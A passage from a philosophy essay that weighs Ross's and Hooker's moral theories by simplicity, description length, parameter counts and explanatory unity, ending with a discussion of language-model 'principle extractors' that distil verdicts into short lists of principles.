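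Ross's theory can be stated in 19 words, or 190 bits: "Keep promises, repair wrongs, return services, reward merit, help others, improve yourself and injure nobody; the weightiest duty wins." This makes it 170 bits simpler than Hooker's. But Hooker's defender can shorten his principle to "Follow the rules whose general acceptance would do most good", which takes only 100 bits. Each short version omits something a stranger would need to reach the verdicts. Hooker's omits the details that help it match Ross's verdicts, and Ross's omits the weights that would settle conflicts. Counting words also gives "internalise" the same complexity as "keep", although "internalise" takes much longer to explain.

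The Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov proposed a measure that does not depend on anyone's choice of wording. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string of symbols is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. *Two-Dimensional Kolmogorov Complexity and Validation of the Coding Theorem Method by Compressibility* (2012) gives the example of a string that repeats 01 many times, which has the short description "n repetitions of 01". A random-looking string such as 011001011010110101 may have no description much shorter than itself. Someone could write the accepted verdicts as a string of ones and zeros and look for the shortest program that prints it. No program can find the shortest one in every case, so in practice people have to use the shortest they can find.

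Programs come in different languages, and the shortest program in one may be longer than the shortest in another. The *invariance theorem* limits the difference. For any two general-purpose languages U and V there is a constant c such that, for every string s,

|K_U(s) − K_V(s)| ≤ c

where K_U(s) is the length of the shortest program for s in U. This is because anyone can write a program in U that runs programs written in V. Adding that translator to the shortest program in V gives a program in U, so the complexity in U is greater by the length of the translator at most. The same applies in the other direction, and c is the length of the longer translator. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) accepts that the constant may be large but calls it irrelevant for sufficiently long strings. A difference of a thousand bits hardly matters if the string takes a billion.

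Statements of moral theories are short, however. *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) quotes Kolmogorov's expectation in 1965 that reasonable languages would agree to within hundreds of bits rather than tens of thousands. The 36-word version of Hooker's principle and the 19-word version of Ross's list differ by only 170 bits, so switching from one reasonable language to another could reverse the result. *LT^2C^2* (2013) calls the constant a "fundamental problem" for short sequences, and notes that for any sequence there is a machine on which its complexity is as low as possible. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) describes how to build a language in which a very short program stands for a long one, as the word "breach" does for Ross's list.

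More verdicts would not help to decide between Hooker and Ross. If the two theories match the verdicts equally well, their lists of exceptions are equally long, so their total lengths differ only because the statements of the theories differ in length. That difference stays the same however many cases philosophers add. When one theory fits better than another, by contrast, its advantage grows with the number of cases and eventually exceeds any constant.

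Samuel Rathmanner and Marcus Hutter, in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), suggest using a single unbiased language for all descriptions, and think that assembly language, the basic instructions of a computer's processor, comes fairly close. But those instructions only move numbers and do arithmetic on them. A program that could recognise a promise or estimate someone's well-being would be enormously longer than the sentences from Hooker and Ross, and its length would depend mostly on the programmer's ideas about promises and well-being. *Simplicity as a Guide to Scientific Metaphysics* points out that even scientists find such measures hard to connect with their practice, because the measures concern strings of symbols, while scientists work with models and equations. The connection is even harder to make for moral philosophers, who write in ordinary prose.

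### Why the number of parameters can mislead

Counting adjustable parameters, as AIC and BIC do, avoids the question of wording but has problems of its own. A cubic equation has four parameters, while a sine curve has only three (height, frequency and starting point). Yet Williamson points out that a sine curve with an extremely high frequency can fit all sorts of data that show no sign of a wave, including data that a cubic fits perfectly. Scientists would think it bizarre to prefer the sine curve because it has one fewer parameter.

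A moral theory can be flexible in the same way. Given a numbered catalogue of every possible moral code, one could hold that an act is wrong if and only if code number N forbids it. This theory has one principle and one parameter, but N can be chosen to make it agree with any set of verdicts.

Williamson adds that one number can encode several. Suppose Ross's seven duties have the weights 4, 6, 3, 5, 2, 1 and 9. The number 0.4635219 contains them all, so a theory with seven parameters can be rewritten with one. If Theory B were rewritten this way, it would have two parameters instead of eight, counting its error rate. Its AIC score would fall from 31.9 to 19.9 and its BIC score from 45.4 to 23.3. It would then score better than the simple theory on both, although its verdicts would be the same as before.

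Counting parameters also ignores the fact that people find some values of a parameter simpler than others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Gregor Mendel, whose experiments on peas produced an average ratio of 2.98 to 1 between dominant and recessive traits, and who took the true ratio to be 3 to 1. A utilitarian gives every person's well-being a weight of 1. A theory that gave the worst off a weight of 1.37 would have the same number of weights, but most people would call it less simple and want a reason for the extra 0.37.

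Because of such cases, Williamson treats the number of parameters only as a rough sign that a theory is too flexible. He also warns against single formulas whose parts have little to do with one another. In his view, defining knowledge as justified true belief joins unrelated conditions and so makes knowledge an artificial category, even though the definition looks unified. A critic could ask how Hooker's rule about ties is related to his concern for the worst off.

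### Moving the complexity into the theory of value

By the 1840s, astronomers knew that Uranus did not move as Newton's laws predicted. Instead of complicating the laws, they supposed that there was another planet, which turned out to be Neptune. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this case to show that theorists can often keep their principles simple by adding to what the theory says exists. Moral philosophers can likewise keep a simple principle about right action by lengthening the list of things that are good.

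Ross shortened his list of duties partly by lengthening his list of goods. He began with seven duties, including a duty of beneficence to increase three goods in other people: virtue, intelligence and pleasure. He then merged justice and self-improvement into beneficence, which left five duties but four goods to promote: pleasure, virtue, knowledge and the distribution of happiness according to merit. The number of duties fell by two, but the total number of duties and goods fell only from ten to nine. Merging self-improvement reduced the total because beneficence already covered the same goods in other people, whereas merging justice replaced a duty with a good.

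Phillips's proposal to drop the duty not to injure people has a similar drawback. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he accounts for the special wrongness of injuring someone by adding an evil to the theory of value, namely wanting or willing another person's harm.

*Ideal utilitarians*, who hold that the right act produces the most good but that pleasure is not the only good, can take this much further. Some say that keeping a promise is good in itself, or that breaking one is bad in itself, and hope to treat all of Ross's other duties the same way. They would add four items to Ross's four goods: keeping promises, repairing wrongs, returning services and not injuring people. Their theory would then have one principle and eight goods, for a total of nine items, the same as Ross's five duties and four goods.

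A utilitarian who counts promise-keeping as good in itself also has to give it a weight. If keeping a promise is worth 100 units of good in itself, then keeping the promise in Ross's example produces 1,100 units and breaking it produces 1,001, so the utilitarian can agree with Ross that one should keep it. But the figure of 100 plays the same role as the weight of fidelity in Ross's theory, and the utilitarian has to choose it to suit the verdict.

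The two theories still differ in some cases. If keeping promises is a good to maximise, you should break a promise when that would lead two other people to keep equally important promises of their own. Ross's duty of fidelity concerns your own promises, so it gives you no reason to do this. A utilitarian can remove the difference by saying that your own promises count for more from your point of view, but this adds another clause to the theory.

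Hooker's principle depends on a theory of value too, because it assesses codes by their effects on well-being. If well-being is just pleasure, the theory lists one good. Heathwood reports longer lists. James Griffin's contains, roughly, accomplishment, autonomy, understanding, enjoyment and deep personal relations, while Martha Nussbaum's includes life, health, bodily integrity, emotional attachment and play. With Griffin's five goods, Hooker would need four exchange rates to add them up, such as how much enjoyment is worth a given amount of autonomy, and a fifth number for the priority of the worst off. Ross would need only four relative weights for his five duties, though he would also need exchange rates for his own four goods.

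A theory with a long list of goods can still be monist, because Heathwood distinguishes the things that are good from what makes them good. For example, a theorist may list many human excellences and say that each is good because it perfects human nature. But some pluralists think that each good is valuable in its own way, so that friendship has one kind of value and achievement another. If this makes some goods impossible to compare, Hooker cannot always add them into one expected value, and his principle may fail to pick out a best code.

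### What can still be compared

Some theories can still be compared for simplicity. If one theory is another with something added, the original is simpler, at least in the vocabulary they share. In Powers's example from Kant, the principle that everyone must treat every person as an end is simpler than the same principle with a clause about the superiority of husbands. The amended version adds a clause and a concept without making anything else shorter. Someone could in principle invent a word that hides the clause, but people who present it as an amendment have already accepted the original vocabulary.

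Williamson finds a similar situation in the study of linguistic meaning. Every theory of meaning must give each word its own meaning, which adds many parameters. But rival theories share these parameters, so linguists can set them aside and compare the rest. Likewise, we can compare two versions of Ross's theory that differ only in whether honesty is a separate duty without deciding how to count everything they share.

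Even so, adding a principle does not always make a theory more complex. Suppes, who was interested in the complexity of the structures a theory describes, proposed that adding axioms without adding basic terms does not make a theory more complex. Similarly, if Ross had said that fidelity always outweighs beneficence, his theory would take longer to state but would leave fewer verdicts open. An exception for husbands is different, because it introduces a new term and a new distinction between people.

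The simplicity of ideal utilitarianism and Ross's theory can be compared when they share a list of goods. Ross accepted the duty to produce as much good as possible and added four more duties. Ideal utilitarianism is therefore Ross's theory with the weights of those four duties set to zero, and is the simpler of the two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a relevant objection by Karl Popper. The family of parabolas includes every straight line, as the case in which the coefficient of the squared term is zero, so it cannot be more probable that a curve is a straight line than that it belongs to that family. Likewise, ideal utilitarianism cannot be more probable than a version of Ross's theory that allows weights of zero. It can be more probable only than a version in which the four weights are above zero, which is the version Ross believed. The comparison also no longer works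 if the utilitarian adds goods to match Ross's verdicts, because the two theories then have different lists of goods.

Hooker's theory is simpler without its priority for the worst off, and anyone who thinks this priority secures no verdicts worth having can drop it. But Hooker's theory is not Ross's with something removed, so we cannot compare their simplicity in the same way.

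## Whether unity and explanatory power can break a tie

Hooker's defenders can argue that his theory explains duties that Ross only lists, so their case need not rest on counting principles. A principle could pick out every wrong act without identifying what makes those acts wrong. Similarly, someone could predict which acts are illegal in a small town by noting which ones its only policeman stops, but his stopping them is not what makes them illegal.

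Two principles can even agree about every possible act and differ about why acts are wrong. Berker (2019), in *The Explanatory Ambitions of Moral Principles*, compares the principle that breaking a promise makes an act prima facie wrong with the principle that breaking a promise *and not being a rational number* does so. No act is a number, so the two principles cover the same acts. But nobody thinks that an act is wrong partly because it isn't a number. Hooker and Ross could likewise agree about whether breaking each promise was wrong and disagree about why.

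### What a principle explains

People who call a moral principle explanatory may mean that it *states* an explanation, as in "an act is required if and only if, and because, it maximises happiness". Or they may mean that the principle is *part of* the explanation, so that an act is required partly because the principle is true. Berker thinks that principles state explanations but are not part of them.

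If the principle about happiness is true, including the word "because", then the fact that an act maximises happiness fully explains why it is required, and the principle adds nothing to the explanation. If we leave out "because", the principle is only that the required acts and the happiness-maximising acts are always the same, which doesn't explain anything either. Necessarily, an object is coloured if and only if it is both coloured and extended in space, but this doesn't help to explain why a particular ball is coloured. Berker also rejects the idea that a principle explains why breaking a promise *makes* an act wrong, because generalisations do not usually explain their instances, and if anything the instances explain the generalisation.

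On this view, moral principles may be only summaries, but they summarise explanations as well as verdicts. Ross's principle of fidelity, for example, would summarise many separate facts of the form "this act was prima facie wrong because it broke a promise". *Moral Principles are Not Moral Laws* holds instead that principles are more than generalisations and do explain things. One reason to agree is that it would be strange to say that Anna acted wrongly because she lied, but that there is nothing wrong with lying. But Berker can explain this. If lying was enough to make Anna's act wrong, it is enough in other cases too, so the general principle is true, but it does not follow that the principle made her act wrong.

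If Berker is right, Hooker should not say that his *principle* explains Ross's duties, but he can still say that facts about the best code do. Suppose you promised to help a neighbour move house and you break the promise. On Ross's theory, the fact that you promised fully explains why breaking the promise counts against your act. On Hooker's theory, the full explanation also includes the fact that the best code contains a rule about promises. Berker's argument concerns principles, so it does not show that facts of this kind cannot explain why an act is wrong.

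Hooker therefore answers a question that Ross leaves unanswered. *Varieties of Normative Explanation* distinguishes explaining a particular moral fact, such as that I was wrong to lie to you last night, from explaining a general one, such as that lying is pro tanto wrong. Both theories explain why you were wrong to let your neighbour down, but only Hooker's explains why breaking promises counts against acts in general. This is an advantage only if that general fact has an explanation. If several unrelated features make acts wrong, an accurate theory will list them, and a theory that traces them all to one source will be mistaken.

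### Distinctions with no deeper reason

Kagan thinks moral philosophers cannot leave such questions unanswered. Zhao suggested that fairness might justify Kagan's ban on dangling distinctions, but the ban is also a demand for explanation. Kagan describes a slaveholder whose intuitions all follow skin colour. The slaveholder has summarised these intuitions correctly, but the summary does nothing to justify them.

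Kagan applies the ban to the difference between doing harm and allowing it. He argues that nothing more general explains why this difference should matter, and concludes that it doesn't. Drowning someone would then be no worse in itself than letting them drown. This is one step in his larger argument that we must accept either that people should always do the most good or that morality makes no substantive demands on them.

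The lack of a deeper reason may not be what is wrong with the slaveholder's distinction. Suppose he says that people owe help only to members of their own community, and that the people he enslaves do not belong to his. He now has a deeper reason for his distinction, but it is no better than before. Most people are so sure that skin colour is irrelevant here that they would reject any deeper principle that made it relevant. And few people would doubt that someone's suffering counts against an act, even though there may be no deeper reason why it does.

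Even so, most people keep the distinction between doing and allowing harm, and Zhao says the same of the distinctions between oneself and others and between friends and strangers. People typically conclude that these distinctions don't need a deeper justification. Zhao also thinks people may be surer of a particular verdict than of the ban, for example that a man who lets a stranger drown is a coward but a man who holds the stranger under water is a monster.

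The effect of such a conflict depends on how sure a person is of each side. Suppose you are 90% sure of the ban and 99% sure that drowning someone is worse than letting them drown, and that these beliefs are independent. You then learn that nothing deeper explains the difference, so the ban and the verdict cannot both be true. Three possibilities remain:

- only the verdict is true (0.1 × 0.99, or 9.9%);
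- only the ban is true (0.9 × 0.01, or 0.9%);
- neither is true (0.1 × 0.01, or 0.1%).

Dividing by their total, 10.9%, shows that your confidence should fall only to about 91% in the verdict, but to about 8% in the ban. Someone equally sure of both would have no reason to keep one rather than the other. Zhao accepts that people will give up some distinctions once they see that nothing supports them. This could push people towards a more unified theory, but probably not as far as utilitarianism.

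### One stopping point or seven

Every theory has to stop explaining somewhere, as Kagan accepts, so the dispute with Ross is about whether seven unexplained principles are worse than one. Hooker thinks they are, because he counts each extra postulate against a theory.

However, Hooker's theory may have more than one stopping point. It assumes that the best code determines which acts are wrong, that a code's value depends on people's well-being, that the worst off deserve some priority, that the code should suit an overwhelming majority rather than everyone, and that conventional morality settles ties. Those are five assumptions, and Ross's shorter list has five duties. Hooker could defend some of his assumptions by appealing to other convictions, but those would need explaining too.

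Explanations can also stop in better or worse places. Berker thinks it would be mysterious if nothing explained why an act I did last week was wrong. But it may not be mysterious if nothing explains why the experience of agony is a reason for me to avoid it. Ross could say that the duty to keep promises is more like the reason to avoid agony. Many people who accept that duty do not feel that it needs an explanation. Hooker's principle raises the obvious question of why my act should be wrong because of what would happen if nearly everyone internalised a certain code, when they have not done so. A theory with seven assumptions that seem to need no explanation may leave us less puzzled than a theory with one assumption that seems to need one.

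But the slaveholder probably felt no need for an explanation either. Familiarity can make an open question seem settled, and people learn to keep promises long before they can ask why they should. Ross can answer that people still feel sure of the duty to keep promises after asking why. This answer relies on the conviction surviving reflection, so the argument returns to how far people should trust their convictions.

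### Parfit's three theories

If fewer stopping points are better, this favours other theories with one basic principle as much as Hooker's. In *On What Matters* (2011), Derek Parfit argued that the best versions of three kinds of theory agree about which acts are right. They differ in what they take to make an act right:

- *Kantian*: it follows from principles whose universal acceptance everyone could rationally will.
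- *Scanlonian*: some principle that nobody could reasonably reject allows it.
- *Rule-consequentialist*: it follows from *optimific* principles, the ones whose universal acceptance would make things go best.

Parfit first claimed that everyone has reasons to want the outcomes that are best from an impartial point of view, and that no other reasons decisively outweigh these. He concluded that everyone could rationally will the principles whose universal acceptance would make things go best. He argued that these are the only principles everyone could rationally will, and that nobody could reasonably reject them. He compared Kantians, contractualists such as Scanlon, and consequentialists to climbers on different sides of the same mountain.

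Many critics doubt that the argument works. In *Parfit, Convergence, and Underdetermination*, Baumann (2018) grants that it works but objects that the three theories still give competing explanations. Baumann (2025) developed this objection into a book, *The Underdetermination of Moral Theories*. In one chapter, *The Big Picture in Normative Ethics*, Baumann looks for a virtue that could break the tie.

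Baumann finds nothing to break the tie among the virtues that any kind of theory might have. All three theories contain the same everyday principles, and each adds one claim of about the same simplicity. None of them seems inconsistent. None is more fruitful than the others, since every verdict on a new case follows from principles they share. No new case could therefore distinguish the theories, so the tie is permanent.

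He also considers *substantive* virtues, which matter only in moral theories. One is agreement with the Compelling Idea, that it is always permissible to do whatever leads to the best outcome. Many people think this idea is the main attraction of consequentialism. But Parfit's rule-consequentialism conflicts with it, because the optimific principles sometimes forbid the act that would do the most good.

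The other substantive virtue is not needing an implausible account of what is good. Philosophers called *consequentializers* take a rival theory's verdicts and design an account of good outcomes that reproduces them. Suppose the rival theory forbids Alice to kill Bob even to stop him from killing several others. To match this verdict, consequentializers have to say that, relative to Alice, one killing by her is much worse than several by Bob. Baumann cites Emet's objection that this makes Alice seem obsessed with keeping her own hands clean. A Kantian can say instead that Bob's dignity rules out killing him. This gives the Kantian an advantage over consequentializers, but not over Parfit's rule-consequentialist, who can simply say that the optimific principles forbid such killings.

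Neither substantive virtue separates Hooker from Ross. Both forbid breaking a promise to produce 1,001 units of good instead of 1,000, so both reject the Compelling Idea. Hooker doesn't have to say that your own broken promises are worse than other people's, either. His theory may even have lost an advantage by matching Ross's. Act-consequentialism agrees with the Compelling Idea, but Hooker's theory disagrees with it because of the rules about promises that bring his theory closer to Ross's verdicts. Baumann warns more generally that philosophers who change a theory to match a rival's verdicts cannot assume that it keeps its original virtues.

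He calls his conclusion about Parfit's theories an informed guess, since there may be substantive virtues he has not considered. He adds that philosophers have long argued about the advantages of these traditions without persuading one another. This is weak evidence that there are no such advantages, because philosophers rarely persuade one another on other questions either.

Parfit's own argument suggests another possible tie-breaker, since it holds that everyone could will the optimific principles *because* they would make things go best. A consequentialist could conclude that consequences alone explain why acts are wrong. But a Kantian can reply that good consequences give people a reason to will a principle, while an act is wrong because of what people could will. Similarly, a parliament may introduce a speed limit because it will prevent accidents, but driving faster is illegal because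 parliament passed the law. The natural test would be a case in which not everyone could will the optimific principles, but if Parfit is right, there are no such cases.

Baumann also uses such ties to argue for scepticism. If two incompatible theories are equally believable, we should withhold belief from both, and if even the best moral theories have equally believable rivals, we should not believe any of them. The argument is weaker against the principles the tied theories share, because someone who could not choose between Parfit's three theories could still believe the everyday principles on which they agree.

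### What ties can teach

Baumann thinks ties can be useful even when nothing breaks them. He borrows an idea from the philosopher of science Martin Carrier, who compared ties between scientific theories to a solar eclipse, which lets us see stars close to the sun. When the evidence supports two theories equally, scientists often still prefer one, and their choice reveals which other features they care about. Ethicists could likewise find out which virtues they rely on by studying moral theories that give the same verdicts.

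Ethicists usually have a stake in one of the theories, so their choices may be biased. Baumann replies that scientists have their own loyalties, and that we can assess ethicists' reasons as well as record their choices. Assessing the reasons is harder. A survey might show that most ethicists prefer the more unified of two tied theories, but they might do so because of their training, whether or not unity is a sign of truth.

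Ties also raise the question of what moral theorising is for. Baumann suggests that people usually justify it by its practical results. It matters which theory is right if one tells a surgeon to kill a healthy person for his organs and another forbids it. This justification fails if the best theories all give the same verdicts. The remaining practical question would be which theory best gets people to do what is right, and psychologists could investigate that without deciding which theory is true. Baumann thinks philosophers may still have reason to study moral explanation, because people constantly give each other moral reasons and can learn to tell good ones from bad. Explanations also matter in practice when theories agree only in part. Hooker and Ross may disagree about cases nobody has compared yet, and what each thinks makes acts wrong will affect his conclusions.

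Tulodziecki is more optimistic about breaking ties, but not because she thinks virtues are generally signs of truth. She argues that even if they were, this would rarely settle a real scientific controversy, because the serious competitors all have virtues. Her main example is the twentieth-century dispute among geologists over whether the continents had moved. Supporters of movement could explain why similar fossils occur on separate continents, and their theory fitted the magnetism of ancient rocks, but they had no plausible mechanism for the movement. Their opponents made progress on specialist puzzles and argued that moving continents conflicted with the study of earthquakes and with the theory of how glaciers formed. Tulodziecki sees no non-arbitrary way to rank such different advantages.

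Hooker traces many duties to one source and gives people an empirical question to investigate when they disagree. Ross cites the reasons people ordinarily give for keeping their promises, and his theory depends less on predictions about whole societies. Unity is a virtue of Hooker's theory, but it is not obvious how much weight it should have against the closeness of Ross's theory to ordinary reasons.

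Tulodziecki also notes that unity is easy to manufacture. "Everything is caused by fairies" unifies all of science. An ethical counterpart would be the theory that acts are wrong because fairies dislike them. It has only one principle, and anyone can make it match all the accepted verdicts by giving the fairies the right dislikes. If unity always counted as evidence, even this theory would have some support.

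She herself thinks a virtue matters to what we should believe when it helps scientists achieve one of their current aims. These include truth, understanding, reliability and the solution of particular problems, so a virtue may break one tie and not another. By this standard, the unity of Hooker's theory might count in a dispute about whether adopted people must support their biological parents, if it helped people settle the dispute. It would be less help to someone trying to understand why a friend is hurt by a broken promise.

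Applying this to ethics raises two difficulties. Tulodziecki thinks scientists can often judge for themselves whether they have solved a problem, whereas ethicists seldom agree that anyone has solved one. And a virtue that helps people understand their duties need not make a theory more likely to be true. Breaking a tie this way would justify working with Hooker's theory on some question, but not necessarily believing that the best code is what makes acts wrong.

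### What would count as an explanatory advantage

Many of the explanatory advantages that philosophers claim for their theories depend on a moral view that their opponents can reject.

| Claimed advantage | Theory | Moral view it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Never forbids the best outcome | Act-consequentialism | Producing the most good cannot be wrong |
| Explains the ban on killing by the victim's dignity | Kantian theories | People have a status that limits what others may do to them for the greater good |
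| Gives no weight to doing harm over allowing it | Kagan's consequentialism | This difference needs a deeper reason, but the duty to do the most good does not |
| Gives one reason for the duty, the motive and the resentment | Ross's | What makes an act wrong must also be what moves a good person |
| Justifies every duty impartially | Hooker's | Morality is at bottom impartial |

Such advantages can still persuade someone who accepts the view about rightness but has not yet chosen a theory. But that person then chooses the theory because it better fits one of their general convictions, which is a kind of fit rather than a separate virtue.

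A more neutral advantage would have to meet at least two conditions. First, people should be able to identify what the theory says makes acts wrong without relying on the verdicts the theory is meant to explain. The fairies' dislikes fail this condition, and consequentialized theories may fail it too. Baumann reports Hurley's complaint that when philosophers rank outcomes to match another theory's verdicts, the ranking may be a "fifth wheel" in the explanation. Baumann replies that they could have reached the same ranking independently, by adjusting their judgments about value and about right action to fit each other. This shows that the ranking could explain the verdicts, but not that it does. Hooker's theory mostly meets the condition, since the value of a code depends on how people would behave. But he uses conventional morality to choose between tied codes, so in those cases what people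 already accept becomes part of what makes an act wrong.

The other condition is that the theory should explain something its rival has to add separately, such as the limits of a duty. Most people think that a promise made at gunpoint does not bind, and that the person who received a promise can release the one who made it. Ross's principle of fidelity does not explain why. Hooker can answer that a code requiring people to keep promises made at gunpoint would make threats profitable, and that a code without release would hold people to promises that no longer benefit anyone. Someone undecided about consequentialism can accept these points, and they connect two limits that might otherwise seem unrelated.

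This explanatory advantage is real but small, and Hooker's theory is not the only one that has it. A follower of Scanlon can say that people could reasonably reject a principle that let a gunman create obligations. Ross could also borrow most of Hooker's explanation. He could say that incentives explain why people have a practice of promising in which threats cancel a promise, and that the duty of fidelity is to do what one has undertaken within that practice. This would explain the duty's limits but not the duty itself.

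## What an automated extractor's preference for simple principles amounts to

Hooker and Ross chose their principles by argument. Since 2024 several research teams have written *principle extractors*, programs that use a language model, the kind of software behind chatbots, to turn a set of verdicts into a short list of principles. The lists are short because the designers set the programs up that way, and they rarely ask whether a shorter list is more likely to be right. Most of the verdicts so far concern which of two chatbot answers is better, and many depend on style. But the method isn't specific to chatbots, so someone could give an extractor pairs of acts, with a verdict about which is worse, and get back a list that looked like Ross's.

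### One extractor, step by step

Several later teams have built on the extractor that Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) present in *Inverse Constitutional AI*. In constitutional AI, developers write down principles, called a constitution, and a language model judges answers by them. Findeis and colleagues work backwards from the judgments to the constitution. They look for the constitution c that solves this problem:

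maximise agreement(p_o, p_M(c)) subject to |c| ≤ n

Here p_o stands for the original verdicts and p_M(c) for the verdicts that the language model M gives when it follows c. Agreement is the percentage of verdicts that match, so it is a measure of fit. The condition at the end limits the constitution to n principles. The program has five steps:

1. A language model reads one pair of answers, together with the verdict, and proposes rules that might explain it. Its instructions ask for each rule "in 10 words or less".
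2. Another model converts each rule into a list of numbers, called an *embedding*, so that rules with similar meanings get similar numbers. The program then sorts the rules into clusters.
3. The program picks one rule at random from each cluster and discards the others as duplicates.
4. A language model applies each remaining rule to every pair and reports which answer the rule favours, or that the rule is irrelevant.
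5. The program discards rules that do not help, and rules that are relevant to fewer than 10% of the pairs. It ranks the rest by the number of verdicts they get right minus the number they get wrong, and keeps the top n.

Findeis and colleagues first tested the program on 30 invented verdicts that followed three rules, one about cats and dogs, one about two colours, and one about two flavours of ice cream. When the program's lists were limited to five principles, a language model that followed them reproduced 87% of the verdicts on average, compared with 38% without a list. The most successful list used five principles for the three rules, two about colour and two about flavour.

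The results for real human verdicts were weaker. Findeis and colleagues extracted principles from 65 verdicts and tested them on 65 others. The language model GPT-4o reproduced 68% of the new verdicts with the list of principles and 73% without it. The list improved fit only when they reversed all the verdicts, so that the worse answer counted as better, and fit then rose from 27% to 66%. A language model has already absorbed much ordinary opinion, so it may reproduce ordinary moral verdicts well whatever principles it is given. High fit is therefore evidence for a list only if the model does worse without it.

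### How fit changes with the length of the list

Findeis and colleagues varied the limit on their invented verdicts. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026), which describes a system that extracts criteria for judging AI-generated media, reports a similar test.

| Number of principles | Findeis and colleagues | *Auto-Rubric as Reward* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 69.8% |
| 3 | 75% | not tested |
| 5 | 87% | 70.2% |
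| 10 | 90% | 72.1% |
| 20 | not tested | 74.4% |

On the invented verdicts, fit levels off after five principles, as expected when all the verdicts follow from three rules. Going from five principles to ten gains one verdict in 30, which is less than the difference between separate runs of the program. In the other test, fit was still rising at 20 criteria, and the step from ten to 20 added more than the step from one to five. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* nevertheless recommends five as the default, at a loss of 4.2 points of fit, because a longer list takes more resources to produce and may include redundant criteria.

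Other teams have settled on longer lists. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), including Findeis, found little improvement beyond 20 to 30 principles. On verdicts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, fit fell beyond that point because weaker principles outvoted better ones. They used 30 principles, six times the limit in the original work.

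Results from a different kind of extractor suggest how much a short list misses. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) describe each pair of answers by 32 features, such as the use of emojis, about four of which apply to any one pair. Predictions based on these features improved on guessing by 67% as much as an unrestricted model's did. Adding more features made the list more repetitive and hardly improved its predictions. An abstract on a similar method, *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, reports that five to ten concepts account for much of the predictable pattern in preferences. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025) finds that short written summaries of a person's values keep at least 70% of the useful information in that person's past judgments.

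Short lists therefore capture most of what is predictable in these verdicts. But the unrestricted model could predict the third that Movva and colleagues' features missed, so that third is not random error. Someone who prefers the short list to avoid overfitting also gives up a real pattern in people's judgments. We can't tell from either model whether that pattern reflects good reasons or shared mistakes.

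### What a limit does

Suppose four principles settle 60, 25, 10 and 5 of 100 moral verdicts. An extractor limited to three principles drops the one that settles five. If the other three then give the wrong answer in those five cases, the extractor still reports a fit of 95%. The fit would be the same whether those five verdicts were about white lies or about killing bystanders.

BIC, which penalizes each adjustable parameter, favors keeping the fourth principle. With 100 verdicts, dropping a principle would reduce the penalty by ln 100, or about 4.6. But getting five verdicts wrong would raise the other part of the score, −2 ln L, from 0 to 39.7, making the total score much worse.

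With a penalty of this kind, whether a principle is added also depends on how noisy the verdicts are. Suppose ten other verdicts are mistakes that no reasonable principle would match. A fourth principle that matched only one more verdict would then improve the fit by 4.3, slightly less than the penalty for adding it, so under BIC it would be left out. If it matched two more, the improvement would be 8.4 and it would be included. A limit of three principles would exclude it in both cases.

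Measuring simplicity by length gives a different penalty for adding a principle. If every word takes 10 bits, a ten-word principle takes 100 bits, while specifying which five of 100 verdicts are exceptions takes only about 26, so the fourth principle is not worth adding. With 400 verdicts in the same proportions, specifying the 20 exceptions would take about 111 bits, so the principle would just be worth adding. The two measures give different results for 100 verdicts, but under both, enough evidence can justify another principle.

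A limit of three principles works like a prior that gives the same probability to every list of three or fewer and zero to every longer list. No amount of evidence can therefore justify a fourth principle. Even if 50,000 out of a million verdicts depended on it, the extractor would leave it out.

A limit on the number of principles does not make an extractor prefer shorter lists within that limit. Findeis and colleagues' program keeps the top n principles, so if n is five and five principles pass the tests, it returns all five, even if three of them alone would fit the verdicts equally well.

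Some programs do specify how much simplicity counts against fit with the examples. *Learning Logical Rules using Minimum Message Length* (2025) describes software that learns rules in formal logic from examples. The software scores each set of rules by the length of a message that states the rules and then the examples, given that the rules are true. This method predicted new examples better than an earlier one based on description length. *Logic-Logit* (2026) describes software that learns rules behind people's choices. It combines a penalty with a maximum number of rules, and drops the penalty after the last round of cuts because the maximum already keeps the list short.

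### Wording, merging and scoring

The ten-word instruction favours some moral theories over others. Each of Ross's duties fits easily into ten words, but a full statement of Hooker's principle does not. A shortened version, "Follow the rules whose general acceptance would do most good", has exactly ten.

Even the short version would be unlikely to appear on an extractor's list. Findeis and colleagues instruct the language model to be specific and to concentrate on the differences between two answers. Someone who followed these instructions to compare two acts might notice that one broke a promise, but probably wouldn't think of a principle about codes that everyone internalises. Showing the model five pairs at a time improved fit in two of their four tests and reduced it in the other two. Their program favours brief principles that stay close to the cases, whereas Hooker wants a single principle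 that underlies them.

Short rules also leave out exceptions. Clifford and colleagues had a language model rewrite mediocre principles after showing it cases where they had succeeded and cases where they had failed. Many of the new versions contain an "unless" clause. One, for example, favours concrete examples unless the request is hypothetical. Powers fears that this kind of revision leads moral philosophers to overfit, but Clifford and colleagues could test for overfitting by holding back some of the verdicts. In these data, at least, the exceptions improved the predictions. With a simple vote among the applicable principles on each pair, the original set matched 60.7% of the held-back verdicts and the revised set matched 64.6%. In a separate comparison, rewritten principles did better than ones that had only passed the same filter.

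Merging similar principles resembles the search for unity, but Ross merged duties he thought had the same basis, whereas an extractor merges sentences with similar embeddings. It might merge "repair the wrongs you did" with "repay the kindness you received", although Ross thought these duties rest on different facts.

How much an extractor merges principles depends on its settings. Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Preferences* that a program required to produce a fixed number of clusters will combine unrelated principles if that number is too small. Their own program merges principles only when they are similar enough. *Auto-Rubric* (2025) describes an extractor that selects a limited number of criteria whose meanings are as different as possible. In *Latent Principle Discovery for Language Model Self-Improvement* (2025), clustering cut the list to about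 half its length or less by the fourth round. *C3AI* (2025) reduced 185 principles to 14 by removing those that were redundant or did not group consistently with others.

Removing duplicate principles makes a list simpler, but it can also remove information about weight, because repeating a principle gives it extra emphasis. When Findeis and colleagues left duplicates in, fit to the reversed human verdicts rose from 66% to 70%. They suspect that repetition reinforced principles that the language model was reluctant to follow.

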